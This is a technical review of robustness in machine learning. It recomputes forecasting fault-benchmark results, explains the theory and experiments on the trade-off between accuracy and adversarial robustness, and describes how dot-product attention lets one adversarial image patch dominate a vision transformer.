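| iTransformer | Attention between variables | 0.529 (3) | 83.2 (11) | 21 |
| DLinear | Linear | 0.562 (7) | 66.9 (9) | 20 |
| Chronos | Foundation model | 0.613 (11) | 165.6 (21) | 17 |
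| GRU | Recurrent | 0.680 (12) | 0.775 (1) | 3 |
| LSTM | Recurrent | 0.733 (14) | 0.780 (2) | 2 |
| TCN | Convolutional | 0.874 (16) | 7.4 (3) | 1 |
| FEDformer | Attention on frequencies | 1.072 (20) | 24.3 (6) | 5 |
| Naive | Repeats the last value | 1.238 (21) | 129.5 (18) | 4 |

iTransformer fell from third place on clean data to last place for robustness, the largest drop in the study. The convolutional TCN and the recurrent LSTM and GRU took the top three places for robustness after finishing 16th, 14th and 12th on clean data. The two recurrent networks hardly reacted to the faults at all. GRU's mean error under faults is lower than the clean errors of seven of the 21 models.

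### The reversal depends on the measure

Since relative degradation counts against accurate models, the correlation needs checking with other measures, which the published averages make possible:

| Measure used to rank models under faults | Rank correlation with clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Median relative degradation (published) | −0.54 |
| Mean robustness ratio | −0.48 |
| Mean absolute rise in error | +0.04 |
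| Mean error under faults | +0.05 |

The correlation is clearly negative for the two measures that divide by clean error and about zero for the two that don't. Zhao and colleagues preferred the median because a few extreme configurations dominate the mean error. That concern is reasonable, but it does not explain the difference, because the correlation between clean accuracy and mean error under faults is still only +0.06 at the mildest of the five severities. Without the three foundation models, the correlation across all severities rises to +0.22.

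On the electricity-consumption data, dividing by the clean error greatly affects the robustness ratio. Under faults, TimesFM's error was 214, a quarter higher than the naive forecaster's 171, but its robustness ratio was 2,090, compared with 85 for the naive forecaster. Nearly all of the difference between the ratios comes from the clean errors, which work out to about 0.10 for TimesFM and 2.0 for the naive forecaster.

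The median has a different weakness, which is that it hardly depends on how much the most damaging faults raise a model's error. Half of the 120 configurations are shocks and fractures, which barely raise any model's error, so the median falls near the border between these and the damaging half. That is probably why the naive forecaster ranks fourth for robustness although faults multiplied its error by 106 on average. It would also explain why the TCN ranks above the LSTM, even though regime changes typically raised the TCN's error by 900% and the LSTM's by 9%.

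Zhao and colleagues also calculated a separate correlation for each fault: 0.925 for shocks, 0.952 for fractures, 0.032 for regime changes and 0.055 for cascading failures. They evidently ranked the models by error under the fault, because ranking them by the published relative degradation under shocks gives about −0.65 instead of 0.925. The two figures are compatible because the models had different clean errors. Shocks typically raised iTransformer's error by 11% and left that of ETS, a classical statistical method, unchanged, but iTransformer's clean error was about half that of ETS, so its forecasts were still much more accurate.

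Choosing a forecaster by its clean accuracy therefore works well if the likely faults resemble the shocks and fractures in this test. For regime changes and cascading failures, clean accuracy is almost useless for predicting which model will forecast best. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by mean error gives a different order, but argue that clean accuracy fails to predict robustness under either ranking. The recomputation supports that conclusion, but not their stronger claim that choosing by clean accuracy "systematically favors" the models most likely to fail, unless failure is measured by the ratio of a model's error under faults to its clean error.

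### Foundation models and attention

The evidence against foundation models is stronger because it does not depend on the division. Zhao and colleagues point out that TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai also had the three largest absolute rises in error, between 152 and 165. The naive forecaster's error rose by 128, so under these faults, repeating the last reading would have been more accurate on average than running any of the three models.

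This is still not a clear example of greater accuracy making models more fragile. Zhao and colleagues describe the foundation models as the most accurate group on clean data, but only TimesFM ranks near the top by mean squared error. Chronos ranks 11th and Moirai 13th. Both were less accurate than N-BEATS on clean inputs and far less accurate on faulted ones.

Attention cannot be the whole cause of the failures either. The four classical methods, which have no attention, had mean errors of 119 to 130 under faults, higher than those of every attention model trained on the datasets. The linear models DLinear and NLinear had errors of 67 and 72, not far below iTransformer's 83. FEDformer and the related Autoformer, which use modified forms of attention, had errors of only about 24. Attention might still add to the damage in some designs.

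### What the most damaging faults reward

A fault raised the error at least tenfold in 884 combinations of model and configuration. All 884 involved regime changes or cascading failures, and they make up 71% of the combinations with those two faults. The results therefore depend heavily on how Zhao and colleagues built these two faults.

The naive forecaster's errors indicate roughly how large the faults are. Shocks and fractures barely affect it, so its mean error of 129.5 over all four faults implies an average of about 258 for the other two. Since these are squared errors, its forecasts typically missed by about 16 under those two faults, compared with 1.1 on clean data. If the data were standardised, as is usual with these datasets, the two faults moved the last reading by roughly 16 standard deviations. Even at the mildest severity, the same calculation gives about five standard deviations.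 A simple check for implausible readings might catch many such inputs before they reached a forecaster.

In the regime-change fault, the input shows the series entering a new trend, but the future that the model has to predict is unaltered, so the right response is to ignore the new trend. When a power grid really enters an emergency, the change continues, and a forecaster that ignored it would be wrong. The test can identify models whose forecasts get worse after a false change. But if a model's forecasts stay stable, the test can't show whether the model detected that the change was false or is just slow to react to any change.

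The LSTM's results leave both possibilities open. On the electricity-consumption data, its clean error was about 0.64, compared with about 0.13 for the transformer PatchTST. The LSTM evidently used much less of the information in its input, which would also limit the harm from false information. Its high error may partly reflect the short training schedule shared by all the models, rather than recurrent networks in general.

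### Milder faults in industrial data

In an earlier benchmark, *Quantifying Robustness*, Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal with smaller disturbances. They tuned nine kinds of forecaster separately on each of six datasets, training more than 10,000 models in all. They then disturbed 10% of the sensors, for example with drift, noise, outliers or gaps. For each disturbance, they averaged the ratio of clean error to disturbed error over severities. A model's overall score is the product of these averages, so 1 means no harm and lower scores mean more harm.

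Across the nine models, those that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust, with a rank correlation of −0.58, close to the published figure for TS-Fault. DLinear had the lowest clean error, at 0.26, but also the lowest robustness score, at 0.28. The LSTM had the highest robustness score, at 0.64, and the second-highest clean error, at 0.50. Two transformers were nearly as accurate as DLinear and scored 0.47 for robustness.

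The score again divides by each model's own error, and it multiplies up to ten results together, which makes modest losses look large. If DLinear's losses were spread evenly over eight to ten disturbances, its score would correspond to a rise in error of only 14% to 18% under each. DLinear's clean error is 0.26, so its error would still be well below that of the undisturbed LSTM. This is a rough estimate, and DLinear could still be worse than the LSTM under the disturbance that harms it most.

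The same experiment also shows how the models handle real changes in the data, because the researchers took the validation and test data from different time periods. The LSTM's error almost doubled, from 0.26 on the validation data to 0.50 on the test data, while DLinear's rose by only 19%. So the LSTM withstood artificial disturbances best but was among the worst at coping with the difference between two real periods. Tuning on the validation data may account for part of the rise, but all nine kinds of model were tuned on it.

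A year later, in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on one score by reporting three figures for each model: its error on clean data, its robustness ratio under the fault that harms it most, and its actual error under that fault. They tested seven forecasters with eight faults on data from an air-quality station, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and road sensors.

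The most accurate model on clean data also had the lowest error under faults on only one of the four datasets, the air-quality data, where it was a GRU. On the other three, a different model took the lead:

- On the wind-turbine data, DLinear and a convolutional network slightly beat the GRU on clean inputs, but the GRU had the lowest error under faults.
- On the transformer data, PatchTST was the most accurate on clean inputs and DLinear under faults.
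- On the road data, PatchTST was again the most accurate on clean inputs, but its ratio was the second worst, and a convolutional network had a lower error under faults.

These reversals are better evidence for the ranking claim than a negative correlation with a ratio, because the leading model predicted worse than a rival once the input contained a fault. However, they concern only first place, which also depends partly on luck on the clean data. Neither of the two attention models, PatchTST and the foundation model Chronos-2, had the lowest error under faults on any dataset. Chronos-2 had the worst ratio on the transformer and road data. On the other two datasets, its ratio was the second best, but its clean forecasts were no better than repeating the last value.

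The faults raised error far less than in TS-Fault. On the wind-turbine data, the worst fault raised error by 32% for a forecaster that repeats the last value, compared with an average 106-fold increase for the same method in TS-Fault. The faults were also modest in size; the drift fault, for example, moves a reading by at most 0.75 standard deviations. Architectures therefore differ under modest faults too, although the most extreme figures come only from enormous ones.

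In this benchmark, Windmann and colleagues also trained five of the forecasters on PGD attacks and then exposed them to the faults. The training reduced the average ratio on the air-quality and wind-turbine data, where noise did the most damage, but increased it on the road data, where missing and stuck readings did the most damage. Resistance to small deliberate changes carried over to noise but not to lost data, so a model's ranking under one kind of bad input doesn't reliably predict its ranking under another.

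### LSTMs and transformers with noisy inputs

The LSTM does not always come out ahead of the transformer. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Robustness of Transformer, Long Short-Term Memory, and Light Gradient Boosting Machine Models*, tested forecasts for a 50-megawatt solar plant in Vietnam. They raised each radiation reading by a random amount, up to a limit of between 5% and 50% of the maximum radiation. At the 50% limit, readings were on average too high by a quarter of the maximum, so the test combines noise with a strong bias. These are the root mean squared errors in kilowatts:

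| Test days | Model | Clean error | Error at the 50% limit | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 March | Transformer | 1,226 | 1,503 | 23% |
| 1–3 March | LSTM | 1,237 | 1,889 | 53% |
| 4–6 June | Transformer | 2,805 | 3,158 | 13% |
| 4–6 June | LSTM | 2,977 | 3,273 | 10% |

Nguyen and Pham conclude that the transformer tolerated the noise best in both seasons. The March results support this, but the June results are mixed. In June, the LSTM's root mean squared error rose less than the transformer's, and its mean absolute error was lower at every noise level. Six days at one plant are also too few to establish a difference between architectures.

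Their third model, LightGBM, combines many decision trees. Its error in March almost quadrupled, from 1,950 to 7,668 kilowatts. However, the researchers gave it only the current weather readings, while the LSTM and the transformer also received a day of past readings, including the plant's actual power output, which the noise did not affect. Because LightGBM had no accurate input, the increase in its error is better evidence for the value of uncorrupted data than for a weakness in decision trees.

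Outside forecasting, *Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder in Classification* (2026) tested the three architectures on data from automated driving systems and found almost no difference in how much their scores fell, although it describes the transformer as somewhat more stable when signals are noisy. In one set of tests, the GRU's score fell from 0.797 to 0.780, the LSTM's from 0.797 to 0.781 and the transformer's from 0.800 to 0.784. In a harder set, the GRU's score fell by 0.060, the transformer's by 0.066 and the LSTM's by 0.071.

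## The argument that accuracy and robustness need different features

In the best-known theoretical argument for a conflict between accuracy and robustness, the patterns that make a classifier most accurate are also the easiest for an attacker to reverse. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for an invented classification problem, and other researchers have since tested whether real images have the same structure.

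### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the invented problem, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of $d+1$ numbers, or features. The first feature equals the label with probability $p$ and the opposite label otherwise. The others come from normal distributions whose mean leans slightly towards the label:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

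Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature is nearly useless, because its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction. A classifier that uses the average is right 99.87% of the time.

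An attacker who can change every number by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, can subtract $0.06y$ from each weak feature. This moves the feature's mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so the weak features have the same distribution as they would for the opposite label. The averaging classifier's accuracy falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and the classifier that uses only this feature still gets 95% right.

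### The limit for any classifier

Combining the strong and weak features more cleverly does not remove the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

when the attacker can change each feature by $2\eta$ or more. With $p = 0.95$, the limit is $19\delta$:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
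|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.5% | 9.5% |

The 19% figure comes from counting how often the first feature and the weak features disagree. On clean data, they disagree on the 5% of inputs where the first feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make mistakes on only 1% of all inputs, so it can follow the first feature in at most a fifth of these disagreements. The attack creates disagreements on the other 95% of inputs, where the first feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these from the natural ones, so it again follows the first feature at most a fifth of the time, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. It could also gain some robust accuracy by contradicting the features when they all agree, but it would lose more clean accuracy than it gained in robust accuracy.

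More training data or a different architecture would not remove the conflict, because the proof covers every possible classifier. But the conflict depends on the attack budget. If the attacker can change each number by only 0.01, the averaging classifier still gets 97.7% right under attack, so it is more accurate than the 95% classifier both with and without an attack. It keeps this lead until the budget reaches about 0.0135, a little under half of $\eta$.

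Tsipras and colleagues also showed that ordinary training produces a fragile classifier even though a robust one exists. With slightly stronger weak features, a linear classifier trained for accuracy (a support vector machine) scores more than 99% on clean data and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and the classifier scores $p$ on both. In this problem, robust training lowers clean accuracy because it discards real information.

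*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, still presents the example as the standard illustration of the trade-off. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) generalises the point, showing that in the models it analyses, the gap between clean and robust accuracy is small whenever the fragile features contribute little to clean accuracy. It leaves open how to find features that are both useful and fragile, and how to replace them with robust ones without losing accuracy.

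### Three premises about real data

To explain how real models behave, the argument needs three premises:

1. Real data contain features that are useful but fragile.
2. Models trained for accuracy use these features.
3. More accurate models use more of them.

The first two would explain why accurate models can be easy to attack and why adversarial training might lower their clean accuracy. But without the third, they would not support the claim that more accurate architectures are more vulnerable.

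Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined these terms precisely. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is clearly positive. It is robust if the correlation stays positive under the worst permitted change:

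$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, or fragile. In the example above, an attack with a budget of 0.06 reduces the first feature's correlation with the label from 0.90 to 0.84, and a weak feature's from 0.03 to −0.03.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that the definition of a fragile feature is too easy to satisfy. For every robust feature, someone could construct a fragile one that has the same value on all real data and differs only on altered inputs. Every dataset would then contain fragile features, so the premise that they matter for real models needs experimental evidence.

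### Training on fragile features alone

Ilyas and colleagues tested the premise by building a training set in which only fragile features predict the labels. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50, then used PGD to alter each training image slightly until the network assigned it a chosen wrong class, and labelled the altered image with that class. The $\ell_2$ budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.5. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but its label is wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

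In one version, they chose the wrong class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every dog received the same wrong label. They repeated both on Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet's animals into nine broad classes. These are the accuracies on normal test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
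| Altered images, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. A network that learned from the visible shapes would label every dog as the next class in the list and misclassify almost every test image. The new CIFAR-10 network instead gave the correct class for 43.7% of the test images and the next class for only 16.2%. It must have learned mostly from the tiny changes, so those changes contain patterns that also occur in normal images of the class.

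A control experiment supports this interpretation. When the researchers altered the images using an adversarially trained network, whose predictions are hard to change, the new network gave the correct class for only 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%. Without strong fragile features to learn from, it learned the visible shapes and matched them to the wrong labels.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) makes the same claim for medical images.

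### What the replies changed

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies to the experiment that the journal *Distill* published that year, showed that the results with random labels are partly misleading. Even a robust feature can acquire a slight correlation with random labels, because the attack pushes it a little towards the new class. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the altered CIFAR-10 images, and it classified 23.5% of normal test images correctly, well above the 10% expected from guessing. When each label was instead the next class in the list, the same method got 6.8%. Robust features therefore don't explain the 43.7% result, but they explain at least part of the 63.3%.

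Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the altered pixels were necessary. He trained a network briefly, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it labelled wrongly. A new network trained on those unaltered images with their wrong labels got 49.7% of the normal test set right. He concluded that such experiments transfer knowledge from the old network to the new one through the old network's mistakes.

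That explanation works for his experiment because the old network chose the labels. It is a weaker objection to the version that used the next class in the list, because a fixed rule chose those labels and the old network could influence the new one only through the altered pixels. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) also argue that their hypothesis predicts a transfer of useful features between networks.

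Nakkiran's reply also limits the conclusion by showing that attacks do not have to use shared features. He trained ten extra networks and searched for image changes that misled his target network but not the other ten. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, his attack reached its chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time on the target network and 0.8% of the time on a newly trained one. PGD did so 99.6% of the time on the target network and 52.1% on the new one. When he repeated the training experiment with images altered by his attack, the new network got 2.5% of normal test images right, compared with 23.7% when he used PGD.

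Some adversarial inputs therefore exploit quirks of one trained network and contain no patterns useful to another. Engstrom and colleagues accept this, and say they never claimed that fragile features cause all adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes inputs that exploit fragile features from those that don't, and calls the latter "adversarial bugs". A network that used no fragile features could still have such bugs.

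A later experiment suggests that fragile features may not be useful for every kind of training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used an ordinary classifier to create images containing only fragile features and an adversarially trained one to create images containing only robust features. They trained new networks on each set and measured their accuracy relative to that of networks trained on normal images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, networks trained on the fragile images reached 65% of normal accuracy with supervised training, but only 14% when a diffusion model learned from the images without labels, by removing noise. For the robust images, the figures were 88% and 86%.

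Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This weakens the idea that they are part of the data and that any accurate model would find them. Supervised classifiers do use them, though, so the problem remains for those models. The fragile images also came from a supervised network, so the experiment provides little evidence about fragile features that models learn only through other kinds of training.

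### Whether robust features are enough

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features and trained a network in the ordinary way on what was left. They started from unrelated images and altered each one until an adversarially trained network represented it almost exactly as it represented a given training image. A network trained on these altered images had a clean accuracy of 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 48.2% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%, and adversarial training gave 90.8% and 82.5%.

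The experiment shows that changing only the data can make a network harder to attack, but ordinary training on supposedly robust features does not produce a network that withstands strong attacks. Robust accuracy fell to 21.9% at the standard budget of 0.5. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on robust images had little robustness under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 2.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

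There is better evidence that adversarial training changes which features a network uses. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2019) found that adversarially trained networks respond less to fine texture. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 11.1% of ImageNet photographs whose textures had been replaced, compared with 6.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, although the ordinary one was more accurate on normal photographs. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also finds that adversarially trained models systematically drop fragile features. It proposes that this happens because each feature the attacker reverses adds to the training loss, and because fragile features interfere more with the other features the network stores.

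### Do more accurate models use more fragile features?

The ranking claim depends on this premise, but no one seems to have measured it directly across architectures. In the closest experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images they had altered using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also misled most often by attacks built on a ResNet-50. This is good evidence that attacks transfer between models because the models share fragile features. But the experiment measures how closely each architecture's fragile features resemble those of a ResNet-50, not how many the architecture uses or how much of its accuracy comes from them.

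Two architectures may also use different fragile features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many equally predictive fragile patterns can accompany a single robust one, and that each classifier may learn its own selection of them. Engstrom and colleagues similarly allow that only some architectures may be able to learn the features that attackers exploit. If so, a more accurate model might use different fragile features from a less accurate one, but no more of them.

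The premise does hold when an experimenter adds features to one simple model. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s using only the pixels that correlate most strongly with the label. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. With only a few strong pixels, ordinary training even produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. But architectures differ in how they combine pixels as well as in how many weak ones they use.

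The results of Itazuri and colleagues allow a rough check with two real architectures. If more accurate models owed more of their accuracy to fragile features, adversarial training should lower their clean accuracy more. ResNet-50 lost 4.3 percentage points, from 75.8% to 71.5%. The less accurate AlexNet lost 4.7 or 7.7 points, depending on which of the paper's two figures for its original accuracy is used. After adversarial training, ResNet-50 also withstood 81% of attacks at a budget of 0.005, compared with 72% for AlexNet. These results are only weak evidence against the premise, because the researchers trained with single-step attacks and ResNet-50 may be better at finding robust features to replace the fragile ones.

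Fragile features also do not always raise accuracy. *Natural Jammers* (2026) argues that they can mislead ordinary models on unaltered photographs. If so, a model might become more accurate by relying on them less, which would fit the positive correlation between accuracy and robustness across recent ImageNet models.

### Whether an accurate and robust classifier exists

Even if real models use features that are useful but fragile, a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inevitable, because a better classifier might do without those features. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the two classes are far apart, but ordinary training places the boundary where a small change to an input can move it across. In this example, adversarial training finds a boundary that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

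*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that image classification resembles this example. It finds that images of different classes in four datasets are separated by much more than the usual attack budgets. If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, the simple rule of assigning each input to the class with the nearest member is both accurate and robust. An attacker who moves an image by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other.

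This is a serious objection to the incompatibility claim for images, but distances measured on a sample cannot settle the matter, because separation guarantees an accurate and robust classifier only if it holds for every input the classifier might encounter. In the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features, noise alone makes two inputs almost certain to differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. A sample from that problem would therefore look well separated compared with a budget of 0.06, even though the theorem rules out such a classifier. A rule based on the sampled inputs would be robust on those inputs but fail on new ones.

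*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that people recognise objects accurately and are not misled by small perturbations, so accurate and robust classifiers must exist for many image tasks. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that models are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that a robust classifier can be highly accurate, but not that it can reach the highest possible accuracy.

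A robust classifier may also exist but be practically impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves a "No Free Robustness" theorem about a family of problems where this can happen, even though each problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy and a learning algorithm can easily find a classifier with 100% clean accuracy.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose each input has 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the roughly one billion combinations. A 31st number is tiny, but its sign always gives the right label. A learner quickly discovers the 31st number, but an attacker can reverse its sign. The other 30 are too large for the attacker to reverse, but predicting from them requires learning the arbitrary rule, and a million examples would reveal only about 0.1% of it.

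### Limited data and model size

Several theorists trace the conflict to limited data rather than to the features themselves. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm or model. In their problem, enough data would produce a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Raghunathan and colleagues likewise studied problems in which the best possible predictor is accurate and robust, but adversarial training on a limited sample lowers clean accuracy. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of this work, reports that the number of examples needed for robust learning depends on the distribution of the data.

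Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. As the training set grew over the range they tested, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained models became less accurate than the ordinary ones. If limited data were the whole explanation for the accuracy lost to adversarial training, adding examples should have steadily reduced the loss. The result fits the feature argument, since an ordinary model needs many examples to learn which weak patterns are reliable.

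An experiment that finds a growing loss of accuracy does not refute the data argument, because the loss might shrink again with much more data. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in the problems they analysed, extra data can widen the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary models before starting to narrow it.

Model size may also limit robustness. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under broad conditions, a model can fit noisy training data without steep slopes only if it has roughly as many parameters as the number of examples multiplied by the number of input dimensions. Steep slopes let small changes in the input cause large changes in the output. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, the threshold would be about 154 million parameters. The real threshold may be lower, since photographs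 vary in far fewer ways than they have pixel values.

Nakkiran gives an extreme example of how fitting noise can make a network vulnerable. The task is to tell nearly white images from nearly black ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 reversed almost every answer. The same network was still robust after one pass through the data. The task has no fragile features in any ordinary sense, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

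Bubeck and Sellke's result gives a model size below which a smooth fit is impossible. Ordinary training may still produce a steep function in a model that is large enough, so the result does not imply that larger models are more robust in practice.

### Regression and forecasting

The same mechanism applies to regression. Suppose $y$ is a quantity to forecast, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each of 10,000 weak features equals $0.03y$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing their average by 0.03 gives a forecast with a root mean squared error of 0.33. A single strong feature measures $y$ directly, with an error of 0.50. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the first forecast by 2 but the second by only 0.06. This raises the errors to about 2.3 and 0.55, so the forecast that was more accurate on clean data is much less accurate under attack.

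A forecast has no decision boundary, however, so even small shifts affect its error. A budget of 0.01 reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy only from 99.87% to 97.7%, but nearly doubles the averaging forecaster's error, from 0.33 to 0.63. A forecaster can also mix the strong and weak features in any proportion, which makes the trade-off gradual. This example shows how a conflict can arise but, unlike the theorem, does not establish a limit on what other forecasters could achieve. Chen and colleagues found in experiments that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models in linear regression too.

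Whether real series behave like this depends partly on how many inputs the forecaster has. For the average of $d$ weak features to be as reliable as in the example, $\eta$ must be about $3/\sqrt{d}$, and the attacker must shift each feature by $2\eta$ to reverse them. With 96 past values, the attacker would have to shift each by about 0.6 standard deviations, which an operator might notice. With the 42,500 wind speeds that the German wind-power network takes as input for each hour, 0.03 standard deviations would be enough. These figures assume independent noise, but neighbouring readings usually rise and fall together, so the real figures could be quite different.

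The argument about separated classes also has a counterpart in forecasting. If similar histories always lead to similar futures, a forecaster that follows the true relationship is accurate, and its predictions change little under a small attack. But no forecaster can be both highly accurate and insensitive to small changes when tiny differences in the history lead to very different futures, as in some weather.

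No one seems to have run a forecasting version of the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. A researcher could alter each history slightly until an existing forecaster predicted a chosen false future, train a new forecaster on the altered histories and false futures, and test it on real data. If the new forecaster did well, that would show that real series contain useful but fragile features. The German wind-power network gives only indirect evidence. Adversarial training made it much more robust with only a small loss of clean accuracy, so any fragile features it had used probably contributed little to that accuracy.

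## How dot-product attention can let one token control the output

The conflict between robust and fragile features could arise in any architecture. Another explanation for vulnerability applies only to self-attention, where an attacker who alters one token can change both how much weight that token gets and what information it contributes.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then computes

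$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key, divided by the square root of their dimension $d_k$. The softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output $z_i$ is the weighted average of all the values, using these weights. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel with different matrices.

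A vision transformer that cuts a 224 by 224 image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels has 196 image tokens, plus a class token whose final vector determines the predicted class. Suppose that all 197 keys match a query equally well, and an attacker then raises the score of one:

| Lead of one token's score over the others | Its share of the weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 99% |

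If one token's score is 10 higher than each of the other 196, the output is almost exactly that token's value. Having more tokens gives little protection, because the lead a token needs to get half the weight grows only with the logarithm of their number. That lead is 5.3 among 197 tokens and 7.8 among 2,500.

A lead of 10 can come from many moderate changes, as in the linear model described earlier. If a query has 64 entries of size 1, shifting each entry of a key by 1.25, with the same sign as the corresponding query entry, adds $64 \times 1.25 / 8 = 10$ to the score. If the queries of many tokens point in similar directions, the same shift raises the score for all of them.

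In an attention layer, one altered token can affect all the others at once. In a convolution, a filter 3 pixels wide spreads a change in one pixel only to a 3 by 3 area in the first layer and a 5 by 5 area in the second. Networks that shrink the image between layers spread it faster, but the altered pixel cannot increase its own weight, because a convolution's weights don't depend on the input.

However, a token that dominates one attention head does not necessarily determine the prediction. Transformers add each attention layer's output to each token's existing vector, and other heads may still use information from the rest of the image.

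### Patches that target the attention scores

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) tested whether attackers can exploit dot-product attention in trained networks. In its white-box attack, the attacker replaces a square of 16 by 16 pixels, exactly one token, with any pixel values they choose. The patch is visible, but it covers only 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image.

They found that ordinary PGD largely neglects the attention weights. The gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. The example above suggests why. The slope of a weight $a$ with respect to its score is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.005 when the weight is 0.5%, 0.25 when it is 43%, and 0.009 when it is 99%. PGD therefore gains little from raising a score until the token already has a large lead, which is a mild form of gradient masking.

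Their own attack, Attention-Fool, adds a term that rewards a high score for the patch's key before the softmax. One version raises the score for every query, and another raises it only for the class token's query. The table gives accuracies in per cent on 1,000 ImageNet images with the patch in the top-left corner. Both attacks use PGD with momentum, which averages successive gradients. The last column uses the class-token version.

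| Model | Clean | PGD with momentum | With attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6 | 49.0 | not applicable |
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel images | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

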